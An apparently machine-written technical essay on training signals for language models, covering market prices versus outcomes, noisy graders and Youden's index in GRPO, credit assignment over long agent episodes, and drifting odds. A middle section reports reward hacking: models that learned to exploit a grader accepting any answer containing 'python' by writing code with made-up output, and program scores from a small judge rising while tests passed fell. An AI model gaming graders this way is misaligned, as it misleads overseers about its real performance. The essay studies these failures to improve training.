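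Choosing between market prices and outcomes as a training signal involves the same trade-off as choosing between an imperfect model of sales and real sales. If prices for a type of event with probability $q$ are consistently wrong by $b$, outcomes become the better guide after $q(1-q)/b^2$ events. For events with a 60% chance, that is 24 events if prices are ten points too high, 96 if they are five points too high, and 600 if they are two points too high. Errors that differ randomly between markets matter less, because they average out as luck does.

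Levy used prices from the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from −1.66 to about −0.42 on a log score measured against the market's probabilities, where higher is better. The much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62 without training. But Levy used market prices for both training and testing, so the result shows that the small model learned to match the market but doesn't show that it became better at predicting events.

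Market prices can introduce other errors. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a warning by the economist Charles Manski that when traders disagree about an event's probability, the price may not equal their average belief. Suppose every trader stakes a fixed budget. Traders with 60% of the money think an event has a 65% chance, and the rest think it has a 10% chance. The first group buys "yes" and the second buys "no", and the two sides balance at a price of 60 cents, even though the average belief, weighted by money, is only 43%.

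Prices are also noisier in markets with few traders, so Lee and colleagues suggest giving those prices less weight. A price can also leak into the prompt, where the model can copy it. Levy found the exact or nearly exact price in 8 of 1,024 news summaries, too few to change the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Training on a mix of market prices and outcomes can reduce the error from both luck and mispricing. For predictions about company mergers, *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a target that starts as 30% market probability and 70% outcome, then shifts entirely to the outcome as the deal approaches its end. At the starting weights, the variance from luck in the outcome falls by about half (0.7² = 0.49), and only 30% of any error in the price enters the target.

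The market probability in this blend comes from a week after the forecast. A later price can be a good label because it reflects some of what happened after the forecast, but not all of the luck that decides the outcome. Suppose an event has a 60% chance today, and next month's news will move a well-calibrated market to 80% with probability two-thirds or to 20% with probability one-third. The later price still averages 60%, but its variance is 0.08, compared with 0.24 for the outcome. Lee and colleagues found in simulations that such intermediate prices sometimes made better labels than either the original price or the outcome.

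Lee and colleagues point out that a model trained only on market prices will have difficulty beating the market. This limit matters more as AI forecasters improve. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on a separate set of questions from May to August 2026. These results don't show how much outcome-based training contributed, because the systems can also differ in their underlying models, search tools and ways of combining forecasts.

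Training on outcomes doesn't impose this limit, and a model's forecasts can contain information that market prices lack even if they are less accurate overall. In a trading simulation, Turtel and colleagues bought one share on each of their 1,265 Polymarket test questions, choosing whichever side was underpriced according to their ReMax model's forecast and adding a cent to each price for costs. The bets made \$52, compared with \$39 for bets based on o1. If the questions were independent and the prices correct, the total would have a standard deviation of about \$14 from luck. Unless many of the questions depended on the same events, the profit is therefore hard to explain by luck, but the \$13 difference between the two models could easily be chance.

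## When outcomes favor the worse decision on average

More outcomes help only if the better decision also has better recorded results on average. Suppose the unsound offer exaggerates what the product can do. 70% of buyers order, but some return the product and only 50% keep it. The sound offer gets orders from 60%, and all of them keep the product. If the seller counts orders on the day, before any returns, the worse offer looks better. With ten buyers per offer, the seller still has roughly a one-in-three chance of choosing the sound one by luck. That chance falls to 7% with 100 buyers per offer and to about one in a million with 1,000.

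Leaving a cost out of the recorded outcome has the same effect. If a free gift worth a fifth of the price raises the unsound offer's sales from 50% to 65%, that offer earns 0.52 of the price per potential buyer (0.65 × 0.8). The sound offer earns 0.60, but the unsound one looks better if only sales are recorded. In programming, the cause may be a faulty grader, such as a test suite that passes programs with errors it doesn't check for.

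*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of grading error. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if its probability also depends on something else about the question or the answer, such as a particular word. Random errors usually average out, but if there are enough of them, they too can favor the worse decision.

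### The direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out where that happens for GRPO with pass/fail rewards. They sort answers into good and bad and define

$$J = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{good}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{bad}),$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that ignores the answer, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

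Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives a bad answer, which depends on one weight $z$ by the same formula as in the seller's policy. The gradient of the log-probability is then $1-p$ after a bad answer and $-p$ after a good one. If the average advantages are $A_{\text{good}}$ and $A_{\text{bad}}$, the average push on $z$ is

$$p(1-p)A_{\text{bad}} - (1-p)p\,A_{\text{good}} = -p(1-p)\,(A_{\text{good}} - A_{\text{bad}}).$$

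Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't affect the difference between the two advantages, and GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$. In a large group the difference is therefore $J/\sigma$. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so with step size $\eta$,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly $J$. Bad answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, the policy drifts with no average direction.

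For the seller's original offers, $J$ is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. According to the equation, raising the sound offer's share from 50% to 90% takes about 12 times as long as it would if sound offers always sold and unsound ones never did. A math grader that accepted 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones would slow learning just as much, because the equation depends only on how likely each kind of decision is to be rewarded, not on the reason for the reward.

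When chance and recording errors occur together, their $J$ values multiply, provided the recording errors don't depend on the offer. If the seller's records miss 10% of sales and show a sale for 10% of the buyers who declined, the records have a $J$ of 0.8 and the seller's overall $J$ falls to 0.08. The seller then needs about 209 buyers per offer for a 5% error, up from 133 with accurate records. Counting orders for the exaggerated offer gives a $J$ of −0.1, and at that value no amount of training will lead to the sound offer.

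### Experiments with reversed test results

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training a three-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight attempts at each. They ran each program against its tests and then randomly reversed some of the pass/fail results. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

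| $J$ | Right programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | New problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, but the speed doesn't. At the model's initial accuracy, the equation predicts that improvement with a $J$ of 0.3 and no wrong programs accepted should start almost eight times as fast as the decline with a $J$ of −0.1. Instead, the model gained three points in the first case and lost nearly all of its ability in the second. Rad and colleagues suggest that declining models may write longer answers, which the software cuts off and scores as zero, lowering $J$ further.

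The two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 differ because of $\sigma$, the spread of the rewards. When most programs are wrong, accepting 70% of the wrong ones spreads out the rewards much more than rejecting 70% of the few right ones does. Dividing by that larger spread makes initial learning less than half as fast. The paper instead attributes the difference to how quickly the last bad answers disappear, but its formulas for that stage predict that they disappear faster in the row that did worse.

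Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems, with 16 attempts at each. With a fixed probability, they reversed every test result for all 16 attempts at a problem. They then scored the model on 90 other problems, mainly by the share of tests it passed. It scored 0.487 before training.

| Groups reversed | $J$ | Average score late in training |
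|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

At a $J$ of zero, the four runs reached an average peak of 0.60 before falling back. The theory predicts no average change, but the noise in this experiment didn't affect the penalty for answers without a code block, so the model could still learn to finish its answers and format them properly. The runs ended far apart, with a standard deviation of 0.34, as we should expect when the tests give no average direction and chance moves each run separately. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift. With so much variation, the final average of 0.355 isn't clearly below the starting score.

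Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of false acceptance and false rejection rates, using a single random seed. In the two settings where $J$ was 0.1, the same as the seller's, scores peaked at 0.82 and 0.84, not far below the 0.90 reached without noise. But the score also peaked at 0.78 in the setting where $J$ was zero, so much of the improvement probably came from formatting. The results also can't show which type of error is worse, because swapping the two error rates doesn't change the learning signal from the tests under their procedure.

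The same $J$ can also have different effects. Reversing 10% of whole groups gave an average best score of 0.891, compared with 0.864 for reversing 10% of individual attempts, though from only two runs. Reversing whole groups leaves the comparisons within each group either all intact or all reversed, while reversing individual attempts scrambles the ranking within a group.

### Why a wrong answer key does more damage

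In the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, each problem came up about 33 times, with new random errors each time. At a 20% error rate, fewer than one problem in a thousand would have had the wrong result most of the times it came up. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a similar effect in a one-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics. Reversing 10% of the checker's verdicts had no measurable effect on reinforcement learning, which averaged over about 20,000 verdicts. But using the same noisy checker to select answers lost 43% of the possible gain.

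A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time the problem is used in training. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied mathematics problems whose keys other researchers had replaced with a model's own wrong answers. They found that 16.4% of these "wrong" keys were acceptable and removed them. Training the same model on the rest left it 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate than training on correct keys, and no better than rewarding the answer's format alone. When only 10% of the keys were wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

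Human mistakes in answer keys reduced accuracy similarly. Zhu and Kang checked 600 database questions and corrected the answer keys for 372 of them. Five models were each 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original keys than when trained on the corrected ones.

The disagreement is largely about what "20% noise" means. If a grader randomly reverses 20% of verdicts, every question has a $J$ of 0.6. If 20% of the keys are wrong, most questions have a $J$ of 1, but the others have a $J$ of zero or less, because the grader never rewards right answers to them and always rewards a wrong answer that matches the key. Extra training on those questions reinforces the error. Zhu and Kang's model earned 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from correct ones, because the wrong keys were answers it already tended to give. A method that corrects for random errors didn't help, even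 when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish wrong answer keys that the model sometimes produces from those it never produces. Only the first kind teaches the model a wrong answer, but the second kind wastes attempts, which can still lower accuracy. In a set of 800 problems, raising the share of the second kind from 10% to 50% lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks from 44.5% to 36.1%. Yang and colleagues also found that the model at first improved on mislabeled problems about as fast as on the others, because what it learned from correct keys carried over. Later, its performance on the mislabeled problems fell behind.

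The strength of this carryover may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct answer keys with the model's most common wrong answers. In most cases, performance fell little until more than 30% of the keys were wrong. Beyond that, models with extensive pretraining in the subject lost less performance. Llama models reached similar training rewards however many keys were wrong, which suggests that they were memorizing the keys.

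Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors can still do harm. In one study they cite, a Qwen model tolerated reversed rewards on 40% of questions, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%, where $J$ was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so the evidence for tolerance comes mostly from one model family.

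### "Rate, not fate"

Rad and colleagues summarize their theory as "rate, not fate," meaning that as long as $J$ is positive, errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. Their experiments can't confirm the claim about where learning ends, because the runs with a positive $J$ stopped while accuracy was still rising.

The slogan describes the average update, but a real run also has noise. At a fixed step size, halving $J$ doubles the number of updates needed on average, while the noise in each update stays about the same. To keep the total noise from growing, the trainer must also halve the step size, so the run needs four times as many outcomes, the same inverse-square relationship as in the earlier sample-size calculations. A trainer who can't collect that many may get a policy that has settled on the worse decision, even though $J$ was positive throughout.

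Many GRPO trainers add a *KL penalty*, which pulls the policy back toward the original model and can change where learning ends. Rad and colleagues show that learning then stops where this pull balances the reward, at a point that depends on $J$. Suppose the seller starts at even odds and the penalty's coefficient is a twentieth of the step size. The sound offer's share would level off at about 97% with a $J$ of 1 and at about 70% with a $J$ of 0.1, however long training continues.

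The theory also assumes that all bad answers have the same chance of a reward. Suppose the seller's policy makes the sound offer 49% of the time, an honest but unsound offer 49% of the time, and the exaggerated offer 2% of the time. Half of buyers accept the honest but unsound offer. If the seller counts orders, $J$ starts at about 0.09, nearly the same as before. But the exaggerated offer has the highest order rate, so unlimited training on orders leads the policy to exaggerate every time, and $J$ falls to −0.1. $J$ changes because it averages over the bad offers the policy makes, and training changes their mix.

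Egashira and colleagues produced this effect in models learning to add and subtract decimals. Their grader was correct except that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they learned to write code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The "python" habit did more harm because answers written that way were usually wrong. A grader that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning; one model switched to Chinese.

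Egashira and colleagues compared a grader that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided grader made fewer errors at first but led to worse models, probably because it pushed their answers consistently too high or too low.

Real graders can fail in similar ways. When Plesner and colleagues used a four-billion-parameter model to judge programs, the scores it gave kept rising while the share of tests the programs passed fell from 0.70 to 0.65. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, that share peaked at 0.87.

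Occasional accurate grading can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues found that with a correct grader at one step in ten, training that would have plateaued early was only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required a correct grader at every second step. In most cases, the models kept the rewarded habit but learned to combine it with correct answers.

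## One final score for a long chain of decisions

An agent that repairs a program or plans a trip may make a hundred decisions before it gets a score. *Credit assignment* means working out which of those decisions caused the result. With only a final score, the luck in all the other steps hides the effect of any one step, so the agent needs more episodes to learn. If the score is the sum of the steps' contributions and the data cover the situations that matter, the number of episodes grows by a factor of roughly the number of steps. Without those conditions, it can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

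### A hundred offers, one total

GRPO gives every token in an episode the same advantage, as *Self-Credit* (2026) explains for multi-turn agents. If an agent makes a wrong tool call at turn 3, then dozens of good decisions, and the episode fails, all of them get the same penalty. *From Reasoning to Agentic* puts typical agent episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-repair system that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The updates are still unbiased but very noisy.

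To see how noisy, suppose that the seller makes 100 offers per episode, each to a different buyer, and chooses between the sound and unsound versions at random each time. The variance of a single sale is about 0.25. If each offer has its own result, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 135 trials per option for a 5% error. Now suppose the seller sees only the total number of sales. The gap between the two versions of the first offer is still 0.1, but the variance of the total is 100 × 0.25 = 25, so the seller needs

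$$n = 2.706 \times \frac{25+25}{0.1^2} \approx 13{,}500$$

episodes per option, a hundred times as many.

By randomizing each offer, the seller can test all 100 in the same episodes. If a single weight controls every offer, the seller can also pool the evidence, and about 270 episodes are enough. But those episodes contain 27,000 offers, whereas about 270 offers would be enough if each had its own result.

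This calculation assumes that luck is independent from step to step. If changes in demand give every pair of sales in an episode a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the total is almost eleven times as large as it would be if the sales were independent.

### When a final score is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that a trainer can recover useful step scores from totals. Given recorded episodes of $H$ steps, the trainer looks for a scoring rule $r$ whose step scores add up to the observed totals as closely as possible:

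$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_i \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^i, a_h^i) - R^i\Big)^2.$$

With $n$ episodes, the error in a new policy's estimated return is then at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate scoring rules and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The *coverage* constant $C$ is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any action in any state more often than the recorded policy did. For a seller who wants to make the sound offer every time, $C$ is only 2, because the data contain that offer half the time at every step. If the data had to cover whole sequences of 100 offers, the constant would be $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

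The fitted rule may still score individual steps wrongly, for example by scoring one step too high and the next too low by the same amount. Jia and colleagues show that such errors do little harm. Episodes that pass through the same state combine different earlier steps with different later ones. Errors before and after that state can cancel in all of these episodes only if the total error before it is nearly the same in each episode, and so is the total error after it. The errors then also cancel for a new policy that visits the same states.

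Jia and colleagues conclude that if step scores work better in practice, the likely reason is weak algorithms, not a lack of information in the totals. But their result leaves out factors that grow as a power of $H$, and these can be large. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, find that the worst-case number of episodes needed grows as $H^4$ with totals and $H^3$ with step scores. For 100 steps, that is a 100-fold difference, as in the seller's case. Their hardest example also closely resembles the seller's, with a single state at each step, two actions and no uncertainty about what comes next.

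Language models pose a further difficulty if the state is the whole text so far. The final state then contains the entire episode, so covering the states means covering whole trajectories, as Jia and colleagues note. Their guarantee is more useful where different histories lead to the same situation, such as the same web page or the same version of a program.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to learners that choose what to try next. Its bound replaces $C$ with *coverability*, the lowest value of $C$ that a single data distribution could achieve for all the policies under consideration. When coverability is small, the paper's algorithm needs at most about $H$ times as many episodes as a comparable method that receives a score at each step. However, the algorithm requires an optimization that the paper calls computationally inefficient,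 so the result shows how much data is enough but doesn't provide a practical way to train a language model.

The algorithm fits step scores and long-run values together, because fitting the scores first can leave the learner stuck with a worse action. In an example from the paper, the first of two steps always pays 0.20, and the second pays 0.20 for action A or 0.19 for action B. A wrong model assigns 0 to the first step, 0.38 to A and 0.39 to B. It predicts the total for B correctly, so an agent that adopts it keeps choosing B and never tries A, whose actual total of 0.40 would show that the model is wrong. This is another case of the hot stove effect, caused here by an error in credit assignment.

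### When final scores need exponentially more data

These guarantees assume that the return is a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie also consider episodes that succeed only if every step is right. If the recorded policy chooses at random between a right and a wrong action at each of $H$ steps, only one episode in $2^H$ succeeds, and the failures all get the same score. They prove that the number of episodes needed to get close to the best success rate then grows as $2^H$. With 20 steps, getting within 12.5 percentage points of it takes at least 262,000 episodes. With a correct score for each step, a few episodes would be enough.

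We could write this pass/fail outcome as a sum of per-step rewards by letting the state record whether an error has occurred and giving the whole reward at the last step. But random data almost never reach the last step without an error, so the coverage constant would be about $2^H$. The result therefore doesn't contradict the one by Jia and colleagues. It is also much less discouraging for a model that starts out competent. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time succeeds in 36% of episodes, which gives the trainer plenty of successes and failures to compare.

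Even two steps can be enough to cause an exponential cost. Chen and colleagues construct a problem in which the agent must find a hidden direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, choosing from a set of directions that grows exponentially with $d$. Let $x$ measure how well the chosen direction matches the hidden one, with $x=1$ for a perfect match, and let $b$ be a threshold that no wrong direction exceeds. The two steps pay, on average,

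$$r_1 = \tfrac13\big(1 + x + \max(0, x-b)\big), \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13(1-x).$$

With step scores, the second reward reveals $x$, like a player calling out "warmer" or "colder", and the learner needs only about $d^2$ episodes. In the total, $x$ cancels:

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac23 + \tfrac13\max(0, x-b).$$

Every wrong direction now averages exactly 2/3, so the learner has to try them more or less one by one.

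This problem falls outside the paper's efficient case because its coverability is as large as the number of directions. Step scores avoid the search because they depend on $x$ in a simple way, so one result gives information about every direction. Their sum does not have this simple dependence.

### How often to inspect the steps

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies how many final results it takes to tell whether one particular step was good. In this model, an episode moves through abstract states such as "valid so far" and "contains an error", and each later step blurs the difference between them. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how much the probabilities of these states differ after a good step and a bad one, and suppose that each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of this difference. If the result arrives $k$ steps later, a test whose false-positive and false-negative rates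 add up to $\epsilon$ needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^k \Delta^2}$$

results. As an example of $\eta$, if each step has a 2.5% chance of turning a good state bad or a bad one good, $\eta$ is $(1-0.05)^2$, or about 0.9.

Solving for $k$ gives the *critical horizon*, the furthest distance from the result at which a step can still be judged:

$$k \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

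With a million results and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, the horizon is about 110 steps when $\eta$ is 0.9, but only 32 when $\eta$ is 0.7. Doubling the number of results adds fewer than seven steps even when $\eta$ is 0.9.

Inspecting an intermediate state shortens the distance between a step and the result used to judge it. Emadi gives the example of a 50-stage semiconductor process with $\eta = 0.85$ and $\Delta^2 = 0.2$. Judging a step 50 stages before the final test at $\epsilon = 0.1$ takes at least 13,700 wafers, but an inspection halfway through lowers that minimum to about 240. If every stage weakens the signal equally, even spacing is best because it minimizes the longest gap. Otherwise, inspections should be closer together where the signal weakens faster. In a simulated 20-step process with three inspections, even spacing had a worst-case error 40 to 47% lower than the other schedules Emadi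 tried.

Emadi argues that the two results differ because coverage gets exponentially worse in such chains. The goals also differ, since Jia and colleagues want a policy with a high return, while Emadi wants to judge a particular step. In Emadi's model, a step that can barely be judged from the final result also has almost no effect on it, because later steps would probably have repaired the error or failed anyway. A trainer who cares only about the success rate therefore loses little by misjudging that step. Inspections matter more when the intermediate steps must be right for their own sake, as in a proof whose lemmas other people will use.

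### Learned value models

A learned value model $V$ can filter out some of the luck from later steps by predicting the final result at each point along the way. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which trainers often combine with PPO, uses the changes in this prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Here the discount factor $\gamma$ can be 1, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the trainer chooses.

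At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the return from step $t$ onward minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate adds no bias but contains the luck of every later step. At $\lambda = 0$, only $\delta_t$ remains. If $V$ is exact, $\delta_t$ is the sum of skill and luck for a single step in Pan and Schölkopf's decomposition. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the luck from $l$ steps later has weight $\lambda^l$, so in a long episode the variance is about $1/(1-\lambda^2)$ times that of one step.

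A smaller $\lambda$ makes errors in $V$ more harmful. If $V$ is too high by $e(s)$ in state $s$, the bias in the estimated advantage is

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{l\ge0} \lambda^l\, e(s_{t+1+l}).$$

The value model's error at $s_t$ is harmless because it acts as a baseline. Suppose the value model is exact except that, when the first of the seller's 100 offers is unsound, it overrates the next 20 states by 0.12 sales.

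| $\lambda$ | Luck, in steps | Apparent gap | Episodes per option for a 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.020 | Favors the unsound offer |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | −0.005 | Favors the unsound offer |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.023 | 26,000 |
| 0.99 | 44 | 0.078 | 9,600 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.100 | 13,500 |

In the first two rows, more data only make the trainer more confident in the wrong offer. At 0.99, the reduction in noise is worth some bias. With exact values, $\lambda = 0$ would be best and about 135 episodes per option would be enough.

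But the value model has to learn from the same final scores as the policy. It reduces the number of episodes needed only if what it learns in one situation also applies to others. Emadi cites experiments in which value models predicted nearly the same chance of success for every early step of a long solution, and argues that the outcomes contained too little information for better predictions. *GraphHCA* (2026) adds that learned value models can be unstable at the scale of language models.

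### Restarting from the middle

If an episode can be restarted partway through, the trainer can save the state before a decision, try each option from there, let the policy finish the episode, and compare the average results. *From Reasoning to Agentic* proves that this comparison is unbiased if the restored state, later policy, grader and odds of chance events are the same for all the continuations.

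Restarting removes the luck that came before the decision but not the luck that comes after it. For the last of the seller's 100 offers, 135 continuations per option are enough. The 91st offer needs about 1,350, and the first still needs 13,500. Restarts therefore help least with early decisions, which are the hardest to judge, unless the trainer can also repeat the same chance events in each continuation.

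The comparison also depends on how well the current policy makes the decisions that follow. Suppose an easy route succeeds 60% of the time, and a hard route always succeeds if the next move is right, but the current policy finds that move only 10% of the time. Restarts will correctly show that the easy route is better for this policy, although the hard route is better for a policy that has learned the move.

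Restoring the state is fairly simple for a mathematics problem, since the trainer can feed the earlier text back into the model. Even restarting this way can add noise to the estimates, so the survey recommends repeating identical restarts to measure how much the results vary. For an agent, the trainer must also restore files, web pages and anything else the agent has changed.

Records of past conversations can't reliably show which decision is better if they leave out something that influenced both the decision and the result. Suppose that half of a company's customers are in a hurry. Staff can hear this, so they give those customers short answers and the others long ones, and every customer is satisfied. The transcripts don't show who was in a hurry. Short answers might have satisfied everyone, and long ones only the patient half. Or long answers might have satisfied everyone, and short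 ones only the hurried half. The transcripts and scores would be the same in both cases, so no method can tell from them which kind of answer is better on average.

### Scoring each step

If a person or another model can score each step accurately, the seller again needs only 135 trials per option. A common approach is to train a *process reward model*, a network that grades steps. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes several versions for agents, including one that learns from the results of sampled continuations and AgentPRM, which grades each action by its promise and progress toward the goal. *TRCA* (2026) grades steps against a written rubric and uses the grades as the main learning signal.

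Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage under any policy is a valid step score, because advantages along an episode add up to the improvement over that policy. The expected return $Q$ is not always valid, because adding it up over the steps counts the same success several times. With the two routes above, the best possible sum of $Q$ is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 on the easy route and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 on the hard one, so training on $Q$ favors the easy route. With advantages, the hard route's first step scores 0.5 less than the easy one's, but the right next move then scores +0.9, so the hard route scores 0.4 more in total.

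Adding up step scores can also reward the wrong thing when a single error ruins the result. An agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time averages 99 correct steps but completes the whole chain without error only 37% of the time. In Emadi's test of 50 solutions to school mathematics problems, 16% had step scores of at least 0.8 but a wrong final answer. Rewarding only perfect chains avoids this mismatch but gives very little signal early in training, so Emadi suggests starting with the sum and gradually shifting to the stricter objective.

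A model can sometimes learn to judge steps without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a model trained to predict whether a solution will succeed must encode information about whether the solution's steps are correct, provided that the model predicts accurately and the steps largely determine the outcome. The guarantee weakens when the steps have less influence on the outcome, as in sales and elections.

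Other methods compare steps across a group of episodes and weight each comparison by its estimated reliability. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes step-level and whole-episode credit in proportions that depend on how unlikely the model was to produce its response. On simulated household tasks and online shopping, this method had the highest average success rates of those compared, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

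*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) instead reduces step-level credit more when the chosen action accounts for less of the variation in returns. The paper reports consistent improvements with three models on household, shopping and science tasks, without training a value model or sampling extra episodes. These simulated tasks contain little outside luck, so most of the noise comes from the model's own later choices. For the seller, the action accounts for about 1% of the variance when each offer has its own result, and about 0.01% when the seller sees only the total for 100 offers. The method would then ignore almost all the step-level credit, which would prevent the policy from learning luck but wouldn't help it find the better offer.

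## Late results in a changing world

The examples so far assume that the odds stay the same during training, as Williams's theorem does. If the odds change, a gradient estimated from past outcomes is still unbiased, but only for the old odds. Suppose competitors copy the sound offer and its success rate falls from 60% to 45%, while the unsound offer still sells 50% of the time. For a policy that makes each offer half the time, the true gradient changes from +0.025 to −0.0125. Gradient estimates from outcomes before the change still average +0.025, so using more of them only makes the trainer more certain of the sound offer, which now sells less often.

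### How much history to use

Recent outcomes describe the present better, but there are fewer of them. Suppose each result has a standard deviation of 0.5, about the same as a sale, and the gap between two options drifts steadily by 0.001 per trial. The trainer estimates the current gap from the last $n$ trials of each option. Luck gives this estimate a variance of $(0.25+0.25)/n$. The average result in the window is about $n/2$ trials old, so the estimate also lags behind the true gap by $0.001n/2$. The expected squared error is

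$$\frac{0.5}{n} + \left(\frac{0.001\,n}{2}\right)^2,$$

which is smallest when $n^3 = 1{,}000{,}000$, or $n = 100$.

| Trials of each option | Error from luck | Error from drift | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.141 | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| 50 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.050 | 0.087 |
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| 400 | 0.035 | 0.200 | 0.203 |

Even with the best window, the typical error is almost as large as a gap of 0.1, and adding older data makes it worse. With fixed odds, 133 trials per option gave a 5% chance of choosing wrongly. If the gap has been growing and has just reached 0.1, the same 133 trials give a 29% chance, and no window brings it below about 22%. A trainer who knew that the drift was steady could fit a line to the older results instead of averaging them, but trainers can rarely be sure of that in real markets. The smallest achievable error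 is proportional to the cube root of the drift rate, so halving the error requires drift eight times slower.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, describe this as a tension between "remembering" and "forgetting". They let the average rewards of $K$ options change in any way over $T$ trials, as long as the changes add up to at most a *variation budget* $V$. The lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee is then of order

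$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

up to a factor that grows slowly with $K$. With fixed odds, it grows only as the square root of $T$. To prove that no algorithm can do better, they divide the run into blocks and choose a new best option at random for each block. Its advantage is too small to detect reliably before the block ends, and what the learner finds out is useless in the next one. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, as it does with steady drift, so does the regret, and the average loss per trial never shrinks to zero.

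Their algorithm discards everything it has learned every $(K\ln K)^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$ choices. With two options and a drift of 0.001 per choice, it restarts about every 112 choices. The best $n$ in the window calculation, $(1/0.001)^{2/3}$, has the same two-thirds power because both methods balance luck against drift.

*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that two other ways of forgetting old results, sliding windows and gradual discounting, achieve the same order of regret as restarting. These methods need an estimate of how fast the world changes. When none is available, *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) uses a second bandit algorithm to choose the window length during the run. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that no fixed window length gives a standard sliding-window algorithm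 the best possible rate of regret, even if the odds change at most once.

When conditions change with the seasons, a learner may need a longer history of results. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) constructs a case in which the odds alternate but one option is better over the whole cycle. Methods that use less than half a cycle of results have a substantial chance of adopting the wrong option, but averaging over full cycles avoids this. A shop that must choose one offer for the whole year should use at least a year of results, even though a shorter window would describe the current month better.

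### What waiting adds

If results arrive late, even the newest ones reflect past conditions. With a delay of 100 trials, the lag in the example becomes $0.001(n/2+100)$. The best window shrinks to about 62 trials, and the typical error rises to 0.16, well above the gap of 0.1.

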